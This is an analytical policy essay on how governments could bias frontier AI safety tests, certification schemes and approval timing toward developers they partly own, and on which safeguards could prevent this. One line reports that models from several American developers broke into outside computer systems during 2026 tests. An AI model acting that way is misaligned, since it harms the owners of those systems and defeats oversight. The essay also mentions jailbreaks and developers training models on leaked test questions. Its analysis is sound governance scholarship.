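In December 2025, the Office of the US Trade Representative accused the EU of discriminating against American service companies through lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives, and threatened to impose fees or restrictions on European ones. It named nine possible targets, including Mistral. A month earlier, South Korea had promised the United States that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies.

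*Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, from the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), makes the fullest case that allied governments are weakening American developers while Chinese ones catch up. According to ITIF, American companies have paid 83 percent of all fines under Europe's data protection law, although they provide only 10 percent of the EU's imports of information and communications services. The Digital Markets Act, a European law on the largest online platforms, covers five American companies and only one Chinese service. Meta's engineers worked 590,000 hours to comply with it.

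These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Import share is a poor benchmark for data protection fines, which depend on a company's turnover, how much personal data it handles and whether it breaks the law. The Digital Markets Act count omits Booking.com, which is based in Amsterdam but has an American parent company. ITIF also warns of AI Act fines of up to 7 percent of revenue, but that maximum applies to prohibited uses of AI, and the limit for general-purpose models is 3 percent. Its claim that Chinese developers face no comparable burden at home is hard to reconcile with the thousands of test questions and samples that go into a Chinese filing.

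Defenders of the laws usually reply that they apply to American companies because those companies are large. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, has long argued that the EU regulates foreign and European companies alike. Her best evidence is a study of more than 5,000 mergers notified to the European Commission between 1990 and 2014. *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?* (Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick, 2018) found no sign that the Commission challenged foreign buyers more often than European ones. In 2019 the Commission also blocked a merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom, which the German and French governments wanted as a European champion. This is good evidence about how the Commission's officials review mergers, but it doesn't show whether politicians choose neutral thresholds when they write a law.

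Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's work on the Digital Markets Act, told the Financial Times in 2021 that the law should concentrate on the biggest American platforms and should not include a European company just to please President Biden. The negotiators then raised the Commission's proposed turnover threshold from €6.5 billion to €7.5 billion. A high threshold may still have been sensible, since the largest platforms caused most of the problems the law addressed. But size is a less complete explanation for why the law covers certain companies when legislators set the threshold with particular companies in mind.

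In *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker*, Omaar criticizes sovereignty policies, calling it protectionism when a government dictates the terms on which foreign AI operates in its country. One example is Britain's preference for computing facilities on British soil. Omaar is right that a server's location doesn't guarantee its security. But a local server can be useful if a foreign government might cut off access, and Omaar acknowledges that American protectionism has made British companies worry about relying on American suppliers.

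Funding is one reason to read the American complaints carefully. ITIF's corporate supporters have included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which are all subject to the European rules. Omaar writes for an ITIF affiliate. Bradford works for an American university with no obvious stake in European regulation. The Open Markets Institute, where von Thun works, and the AI Now Institute, which published his chapter, rely mainly on charitable foundations and campaign against the power of large technology companies. Uuk's newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, a donor-funded group that wants strict AI rules.

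The AI Act's threshold will soon provide a better test than any of these arguments. The European Commission says the threshold of 10^25 operations is under review, and there are good technical reasons to change it. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) notes that more efficient training undermines a threshold based on computing power, because a dangerous model may need fewer operations than before. This supports lowering the threshold or testing what models can do. If the Commission instead raised the threshold just enough to exempt Mistral but not the largest American models, it would need to show that Mistral's models were less dangerous as well as smaller.

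## How AI safety rules could favour state-linked developers, and how to prevent it

A government that tests frontier models, the most capable of their time, sets the threshold, chooses the tests and testers, and decides how to respond to an accident. Each choice could help a developer in which the state has an interest. There is no documented case of a government using a frontier safety test to protect such a developer, so the argument rests on governments' opportunities and incentives, and on how they have treated other products.

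### Which governments have a stake in a developer

| Government | Tie to developers | Role in regulating or testing models |
|---|---|---|
| China | State funds hold shares in DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot | The internet regulator, the CAC, must accept a public chatbot before launch |
| United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi's government funds the institute behind the Falcon models, and its investor Mubadala holds shares in G42 | No known compulsory test before release |
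| Saudi Arabia | The sovereign wealth fund controls Humain | No known compulsory test before release |
| France | The public bank Bpifrance has a small stake in Mistral | A national institute evaluates models, and the European Commission enforces the AI Act |
| South Korea | The science ministry gives chosen teams computing power | The same ministry enforces the safety duties in the AI Basic Act |
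| United States | OpenAI has discussed a 5 percent stake with the government | The Commerce Department tests models and has restricted access to some |

The Chinese state has more say in DeepSeek than the other outside investors. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek takes outside money for the first time*, the others had to invest through a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, with no vote and a five-year lock-up, while the state's AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan and, according to Fortune, controlled nearly the whole company before the round, so the fund can probably influence him more easily than outvote him. While the deal was still open, The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* said DeepSeek was becoming a "state-backed national champion".

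Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had raised more than 10 billion yuan by April 2025, partly from a Beijing government fund for AI. Its founder and chairman were still the controlling shareholders, according to The Star's *China AI unicorn Zhipu eyes IPO filing this year after DeepSeek’s success* (2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is linked to ByteDance, which makes the chatbot Doubao. In 2021 a company backed by a fund that the CAC helped set up took a 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on that subsidiary's board.

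The Gulf states have used their wealth to enter the AI industry. Aaronson cites a Saudi plan from March 2024 to invest $40 billion in AI developers at home and abroad, more than most countries could afford. Humain's Arabic model, ALLaM, began at the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which also enforces the country's data protection law. MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI in 2024, so a developer can be linked to a foreign government as well as its own.

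A US government stake in OpenAI is only a proposal. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reported that the talks had lasted over a year and that the shares might go into a "Public Wealth Fund" for American citizens. The talks were still "conceptual" in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*, and neither side had announced an agreement by early December.

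Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* calculates that the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. A safety decision that lowered the company's value by a tenth would cost the public fund more than $4 billion. That potential loss gives the government a stronger financial motive to avoid such a decision than a share of the dividends would, because a company's value can fall as soon as investors expect lower profits. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises the possibility of a regulatory conflict.

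OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly wants every leading American developer to contribute the same share. That would weaken the government's reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic or Google, but give it a reason to favour all three over DeepSeek and Mistral. Developers may even want a state shareholder for this reason. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

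### How each step of a safety regime could favour a home firm

A safety regime begins by defining which models it covers. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, give 10^24 training operations as an example threshold. All five models in the earlier comparison of European and South Korean thresholds exceeded it, including South Korea's A.X K1. A threshold that low leaves a government little room to exempt its own developers, and anyone can see where it is set.

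An exemption for military or security systems is harder to check. A state-linked developer may be more likely to sell to the armed forces, and the model it sells them might be exempt from civilian tests even if a nearly identical one runs a public chatbot. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security rules, partly because governments often don't publish them. An outsider who finds no such rule can't tell whether a secret one exists.

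Next, the government chooses the tests. It can concentrate on dangers that the home model handles well, or set the pass mark just below that model's score. Outsiders can spot this if the government publishes the tests and results, but leaked questions are harder to detect. The home developer's engineers may have helped to write the questions, as Huawei and Lenovo helped to write WAPI, and could then train their model on them. An evaluator could check for this by writing new questions of the same difficulty. If the home model scored 95 percent on the official questions but only 80 on the new ones, while a foreign model scored 90 on both, the home model had probably been trained on the official questions.

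The testers also need access to the model. For many tests they only need to send prompts, but to search for hidden behaviour they may need the weights. Trager and colleagues warn that inspectors could learn a developer's algorithms, data methods and training settings, and that governments might use inspections to find out what foreign competitors can do. A government with shares in a home developer could profit from this information. A foreign developer that refused access would fail for not cooperating, and outsiders would struggle to judge whether the demand had been reasonable. They would also be unlikely to find out if a secret had reached the home developer.

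Among foreign developers, a requirement to hand over weights would have little effect on DeepSeek, which already publishes its weights, but it could keep out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models are closed.

The regulator then has to decide whether the results are good enough and when to announce the decision. Delay is probably the easiest form of favouritism to hide. The American evaluators estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind the frontier. If a home developer were that far behind, an eight-month wait for approval of a leading foreign model would let the developer roughly match that model by the time customers could buy it. Outsiders could compare average waiting times, but the regulator can always reply that one model was more complicated than another.

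Private negotiations cause a similar problem. An American executive order of 2 June introduced a voluntary cybersecurity review 30 days before a model's release, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). In July, Fortune's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S. officials* (2026) reported on OpenAI's discussions with the government. Such talks may make a model safer, but competitors can't tell whether officials would have accepted the same changes from them.

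Finally, the government has to respond when something goes wrong. The June order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, cited a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Evaluators find jailbreaks in most models, so a government can nearly always find a reason to act against a developer it dislikes. The order is poor evidence of favouritism, since OpenAI faced a restriction too. To detect bias in responses to incidents, outsiders would need a public register of what each developer reported and what the government did. The register could still be incomplete, because a state-linked developer might settle an incident privately with its owner.

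### Two models with the same test scores

Suppose a government tests two models before release, one from a domestic developer that is 10 percent owned by a state fund and one from a foreign developer. Each of four published tests is worth up to 20 points, and a panel of officials awards up to 20 more for the "trustworthiness of the supplier". A model needs 87 points to pass, so even one with full marks on the published tests needs at least 7 points from the panel.

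| | Home model | Foreign model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 19 | 19 |
| Resists hijacking | 18 | 18 |
| Writes secure code | 19 | 19 |
| Obeys an order to stop | 20 | 20 |
| Trustworthiness of the supplier | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 91 | 82 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The panel controls only a fifth of the points, but the nine-point difference between its scores for the two models decides the result. Even with perfect test scores, the foreign model would get only 86 points and fail. The home model could score as low as 72 out of 80 on the tests and still pass. Officials could truthfully tell the public that both models took the same tests and needed the same total.

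The panel might have given the low trustworthiness score honestly, fearing that the foreign government will cut off access or order the developer to install a harmful update. The foreign developer could greatly reduce both risks by placing a copy of the model in a data centre controlled by the home government and agreeing that no update takes effect until evaluators have tested it. If the panel then raised the trustworthiness score to 12, the model would pass with 88, and the officials' concern would look sincere. If the score stayed at 6 without explanation, protection or retaliation would become a more likely motive. But the developer might reasonably refuse to provide a copy, for fear that it would reach the home competitor.

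One pair of decisions is weak statistical evidence that a model's origin affected the result. If the panel tossed a coin for each model, the home model would pass and the foreign one fail a quarter of the time. Three such pairs in a row would occur by chance only once in 64 times, so they would be good evidence, though they wouldn't show why origin mattered. But few developers make frontier models and two models rarely get the same scores, so outsiders might have to wait years for three good comparisons.

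### Why governments might abuse safety tests

Aaronson gives several reasons why officials might distort trade in AI. Domestic companies press them to limit foreign competitors, and officials may want to change another government's behaviour or hold back its technology. They may also believe that they can keep control of sensitive data only by using domestic suppliers. A safety test could serve any of these aims. Officials are more tempted to distort trade if they see AI as a race with one winner, a view Aaronson considers mistaken.

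Governments already favour home developers in other ways. The European Union reserves time on some of its supercomputers for European entities, and 17 Chinese cities have promised start-ups vouchers for computing power. The United States has restricted China's access to chips, data and capital. Aaronson's evidence is mostly about policies like these. It shows that governments are willing to help home developers, but not that they will misuse safety tests to do so. Aaronson finds that most countries have not adopted such policies. Those that have adopted them tend to be rich and already strong in AI. They are also the most likely to write tests for frontier models.

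AI tests are still immature, which gives officials a lot of discretion. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) advised that certification schemes should adjust their technical criteria as the technology changes. A regulator that follows this advice will often have good reason to change a test or move a pass mark. A protectionist regulator could give the same reason for a change that excludes a new foreign model.

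Vague rules can also deter foreign companies without officials having to reject anyone. In 2023 China restricted exports of "important data" without clearly defining the term. European officials warned that the confusion could drive away investment, and some foreign companies still didn't understand the definition after China revised the rules in 2024. A term like "unacceptable AI risk" could be just as hard to interpret.

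Secrecy is also easier to justify for AI than for most products. If evaluators find a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a biological weapon, publishing the prompt could help someone produce one. A government therefore has a legitimate reason to withhold its evidence that the model is dangerous.

### Why they might hold back

A false accusation against an open-weight model is risky, because any competent laboratory can download it and repeat the test. Closed models are harder to check, since other evaluators depend on the developer for access and may not get the same version. Britain and the United States evaluated Kimi K3 jointly, which shows that governments can share this work, at least when they are allies.

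Open-weight models are also hard to keep out. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between models. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually sensitive to price, so these figures don't describe the whole market. Still, given this growth, many people would probably look for a way around a ban. A government could enforce a ban in its own offices and in large companies, but not on every private computer.

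A ban also hurts domestic users, including any business that could work better or more cheaply with the foreign model. Aaronson argues that protected developers may become lazy and raise their prices. The evidence on how foreign competition affects innovation is mixed. One study linked competition from Chinese imports to more innovation in Europe, while another found that it reduced innovation in the United States. Governments sometimes discourage the use of foreign products despite these losses. China, for example, discouraged its AI developers from buying Nvidia's H200, although it was better than the domestic chips available to them.

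Safety rules also address real dangers. Models from several American developers broke into outside computer systems during tests in 2026, and a responsible regulator would want to know whether a new model might do the same. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed compulsory tests before release and giving the government power to block unsafe models. Anthropic might gain from such a rule if it could pass the tests more easily than its competitors, but that wouldn't make the tests useless. A foreign model that fails a sound test should stay off the market even if a state-owned developer profits as a result.

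Governments also have a good reason, largely unrelated to safety or protectionism, to prefer domestic models. Foreign models can become unavailable, as when the order to Anthropic cut off foreign customers overnight. A hospital or bank can't assume that the next interruption will last only a few weeks.

Graylin and Rosenwasser treat new models from China, Brazil and Japan as responses to the order. China's GLM-5.2 came out the day after the order, so Z.ai must have built it earlier, although the order may have influenced how the company advertised it. Governments' longer-term choices are better evidence that they want alternatives. Singapore's national model and the Emirati model K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights their developers can keep whatever China does.

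The fear of losing access to a foreign model justifies keeping a second supplier or a local copy, but not banning the model. It also favours open-weight models over closed ones, regardless of who made them. If a regulator says it is worried about interruptions but rejects a downloadable Chinese model along with a closed American one, it needs another reason for rejecting the Chinese model, such as the risk of hidden behaviour.

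### Certifying countries instead of models

Trager and colleagues propose an international system in which governments would certify each other's regulators. It would work as follows:

1. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards with the help of national regulators and developers.
2. Each country would write the standards into its law. Its own regulator might license frontier models, the firms that train them, and large data centres.
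3. The organisation would certify a country if its laws met the standards and its regulator could enforce them.
4. Certified countries would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified ones. They could also refuse to export AI chips to them.
5. In the strictest version, a country would have to adopt these bans to keep its own certificate.

The last condition is meant to make the system self-enforcing. Governments usually prefer to let others take on the burden of punishing a country that breaks an agreement. Under this condition, the ban would be automatic, and governments would have to negotiate a change to avoid it.

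Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries supervise their airlines, but relies on national governments to act on the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses whether a country meets the organisation's standards, and can restrict that country's airlines if it doesn't. Because the FAA assesses the country's regulator, a careful airline can suffer for its government's failings. The FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021, and for more than two years Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States, while US airlines could expand. That helped US airlines, but it isn't evidence that the FAA acted to benefit them.

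The ban on imports from uncertified countries is an origin-based exclusion, because it would keep out even a model that passed every test. A good argument for the ban is that testing a finished model can't show whether the developer protected the weights from thieves or hid an accident during training, while a competent regulator in the developer's country could find out. The ban also discourages lax regulation, since without it a country could attract developers with weak rules and still sell their models everywhere. But the same ban could also protect a home developer from foreign competitors.

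The proposal is especially weak for state-linked developers because each government would inspect its own firms, partly to protect the firms' secrets from foreign inspectors. A government that owned part of a developer would therefore supervise its own investment. The international body would audit the regulator but might never examine the developer's model, and a certificate could give the developer access to every other member's market.

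Who controls the organisation would matter as much as the standards it sets. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries most advanced in AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. This might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would also give the countries with the most valuable developers influence over who else could sell. A government could even recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, if those were too sensitive to share, and the organisation could adopt it. Trager and colleagues recognise the danger of political misuse and also want technical experts and countries without frontier developers on the board.

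The European Union already judges other countries' laws before it lets personal data flow to them freely. The European Commission proposes a decision, the data protection authorities give an opinion, and member states' representatives must approve it. By 2024 only 15 countries had qualified, according to Aaronson. The EU's highest court has twice annulled decisions that approved the United States, so courts can check such a system, but companies can't count on an approval lasting.

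The historical evidence for certification is encouraging but hard to interpret. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, when it carried thousands of times as many passengers, though better aircraft must explain much of that improvement. They also cite an international anti-money-laundering body, which reported that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. They acknowledge that it is difficult to tell whether this reduced money laundering.

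The legal case for the import bans is also less secure than Trager and colleagues suggest. They argue that WTO rules would probably allow the bans, partly because the bans would enforce an international standard. But the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade defines an international body as one open to all WTO members. The standard might not qualify if a few allied governments started the system among themselves, which Trager and colleagues consider a possible first step. A complainant could also argue that testing the model itself would restrict trade less than a ban. Lancieri expects countries with similar interests to form such clubs, but also expects conflicting interests to push them towards isolation.

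A certificate could reduce protectionism if it required members to accept models from certified countries as well as to exclude those from other countries. The proposal is much clearer about exclusion than about acceptance. It would let a leading country run its own assessments in addition to the international ones, so that country could still fail a foreign model on a criterion it had invented.

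### Safeguards and what they cost

If a regulator published its tests and pass marks, and applied them to state-linked developers too, many kinds of favouritism would become visible. China's chatbot filings are a partial precedent. But developers can train their models to pass published tests. To limit this, the regulator could publish the method and some sample questions, and keep the other questions secret until it has replaced them. It would have to keep writing new questions, and it could never publish the most dangerous ones. Equal treatment would also require a rule that any model sold to the public must take these tests, even if the army also uses it.

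Outside evaluators make a result more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared its inspections to elevator inspections, saying that if a sign showed that the owner had inspected the elevator, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility". Testing organisations in the electrical industry review each other's work under rules set by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and an accreditation body checks the organisations that certify forests for sustainable wood. These arrangements need enough qualified evaluators, but few people can test a frontier model thoroughly. Evaluators paid by developers have a reason to be lenient, and a government that pays them may choose people who agree with it.

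Evaluators can partly protect a developer's secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency lets only a few staff see foreign intelligence, makes them sign nondisclosure agreements and punishes leaks. A centre like the one where British inspectors read Huawei's code could hold a model's weights on computers with no internet connection. Such a centre would be expensive, and a developer might still worry that inspectors would remember its secrets after they left.

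A developer that fails should get written reasons and be able to appeal to someone who doesn't answer to the regulator. The panel in the earlier example would then have to explain its six points. Secret evidence makes an appeal harder but not impossible. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind farm projects near a navy site in Oregon. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court didn't decide whether the security concern was justified. Britain goes further in some cases by letting a security-cleared lawyer examine secret evidence on behalf of someone who can't see it.

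A two-year appeal would outlast most AI models. For appeals to be useful, courts would have to decide them within weeks or, if the alleged danger was modest, let the model stay on the market in the meantime. Both options increase the risk that a judge with little technical knowledge lets a dangerous model through.

Recognising foreign test results would save developers from repeating the same test in every country, and would give a biased regulator fewer chances to fail them. The IEC bars members of its system from duplicate testing, partly to keep them from making the process more political. Recognition is harder for security testing. About 30 governments accept each other's certificates for secure information technology under the Common Criteria agreement, to which China doesn't belong. In 2014 they agreed to limit general recognition to fairly basic levels of testing, which suggests that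 even friendly governments don't fully trust each other's testing. Recognition also spreads mistakes, because one careless or biased regulator could open every participating market to its own national champion.

Governments could begin by recognising each other's AI tests where they share a purpose, such as checking resistance to hijacking, while keeping the right to repeat a random sample of those tests. They would be unlikely to agree on tests of political content. China wouldn't accept an American certificate that a chatbot gives suitable answers about Tibet, and no safety agreement requires it to.

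An expiry date would force officials to justify a restriction again after the danger or the model has changed. WTO rules require members to end anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods sold abroad too cheaply, after five years unless a review finds that the harm would probably continue or return. Some American duties have survived these reviews for over 30 years, so the reviews can become routine. Five years would also be far too long for AI. A restriction might instead lapse after six months, or when the developer submits a new version, unless the regulator publishes fresh evidence. This would mean more work for a small staff, and an important restriction might lapse because nobody renewed it in time.

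The most direct safeguard against favouring state-linked developers is to separate the officials who manage the government's shareholding from the regulator. Telecoms provides the best precedent, because many governments opened the market to competitors while they still owned the main telephone company. WTO principles from 1996 require the regulator to be separate from every telephone company and impartial between them. EU law also requires governments that own a telecoms company to keep ownership separate from regulation. The finding that state ownership affected European connection charges less where regulators were more independent suggests, but doesn't prove, that separation helps.

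A government that owns shares in an AI developer could put them in a fund that has no board seat and no contact with the safety agency, and could give the agency's head a fixed term. South Korea's science ministry both supports developers and enforces safety rules, so one of those jobs would have to move elsewhere. That would make staffing harder, because few people understand frontier models and both offices would need them.

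Formally separating the state's roles as owner and regulator may also change little. China accepted the WTO's telecoms principles, which call for this separation, when it joined in 2001. One state body holds the shares in its telephone companies and a ministry regulates them, but both answer to the same leadership. Selling the shares would remove the financial conflict, though Germany's support for the privately owned Aleph Alpha suggests it might not end the favouritism.
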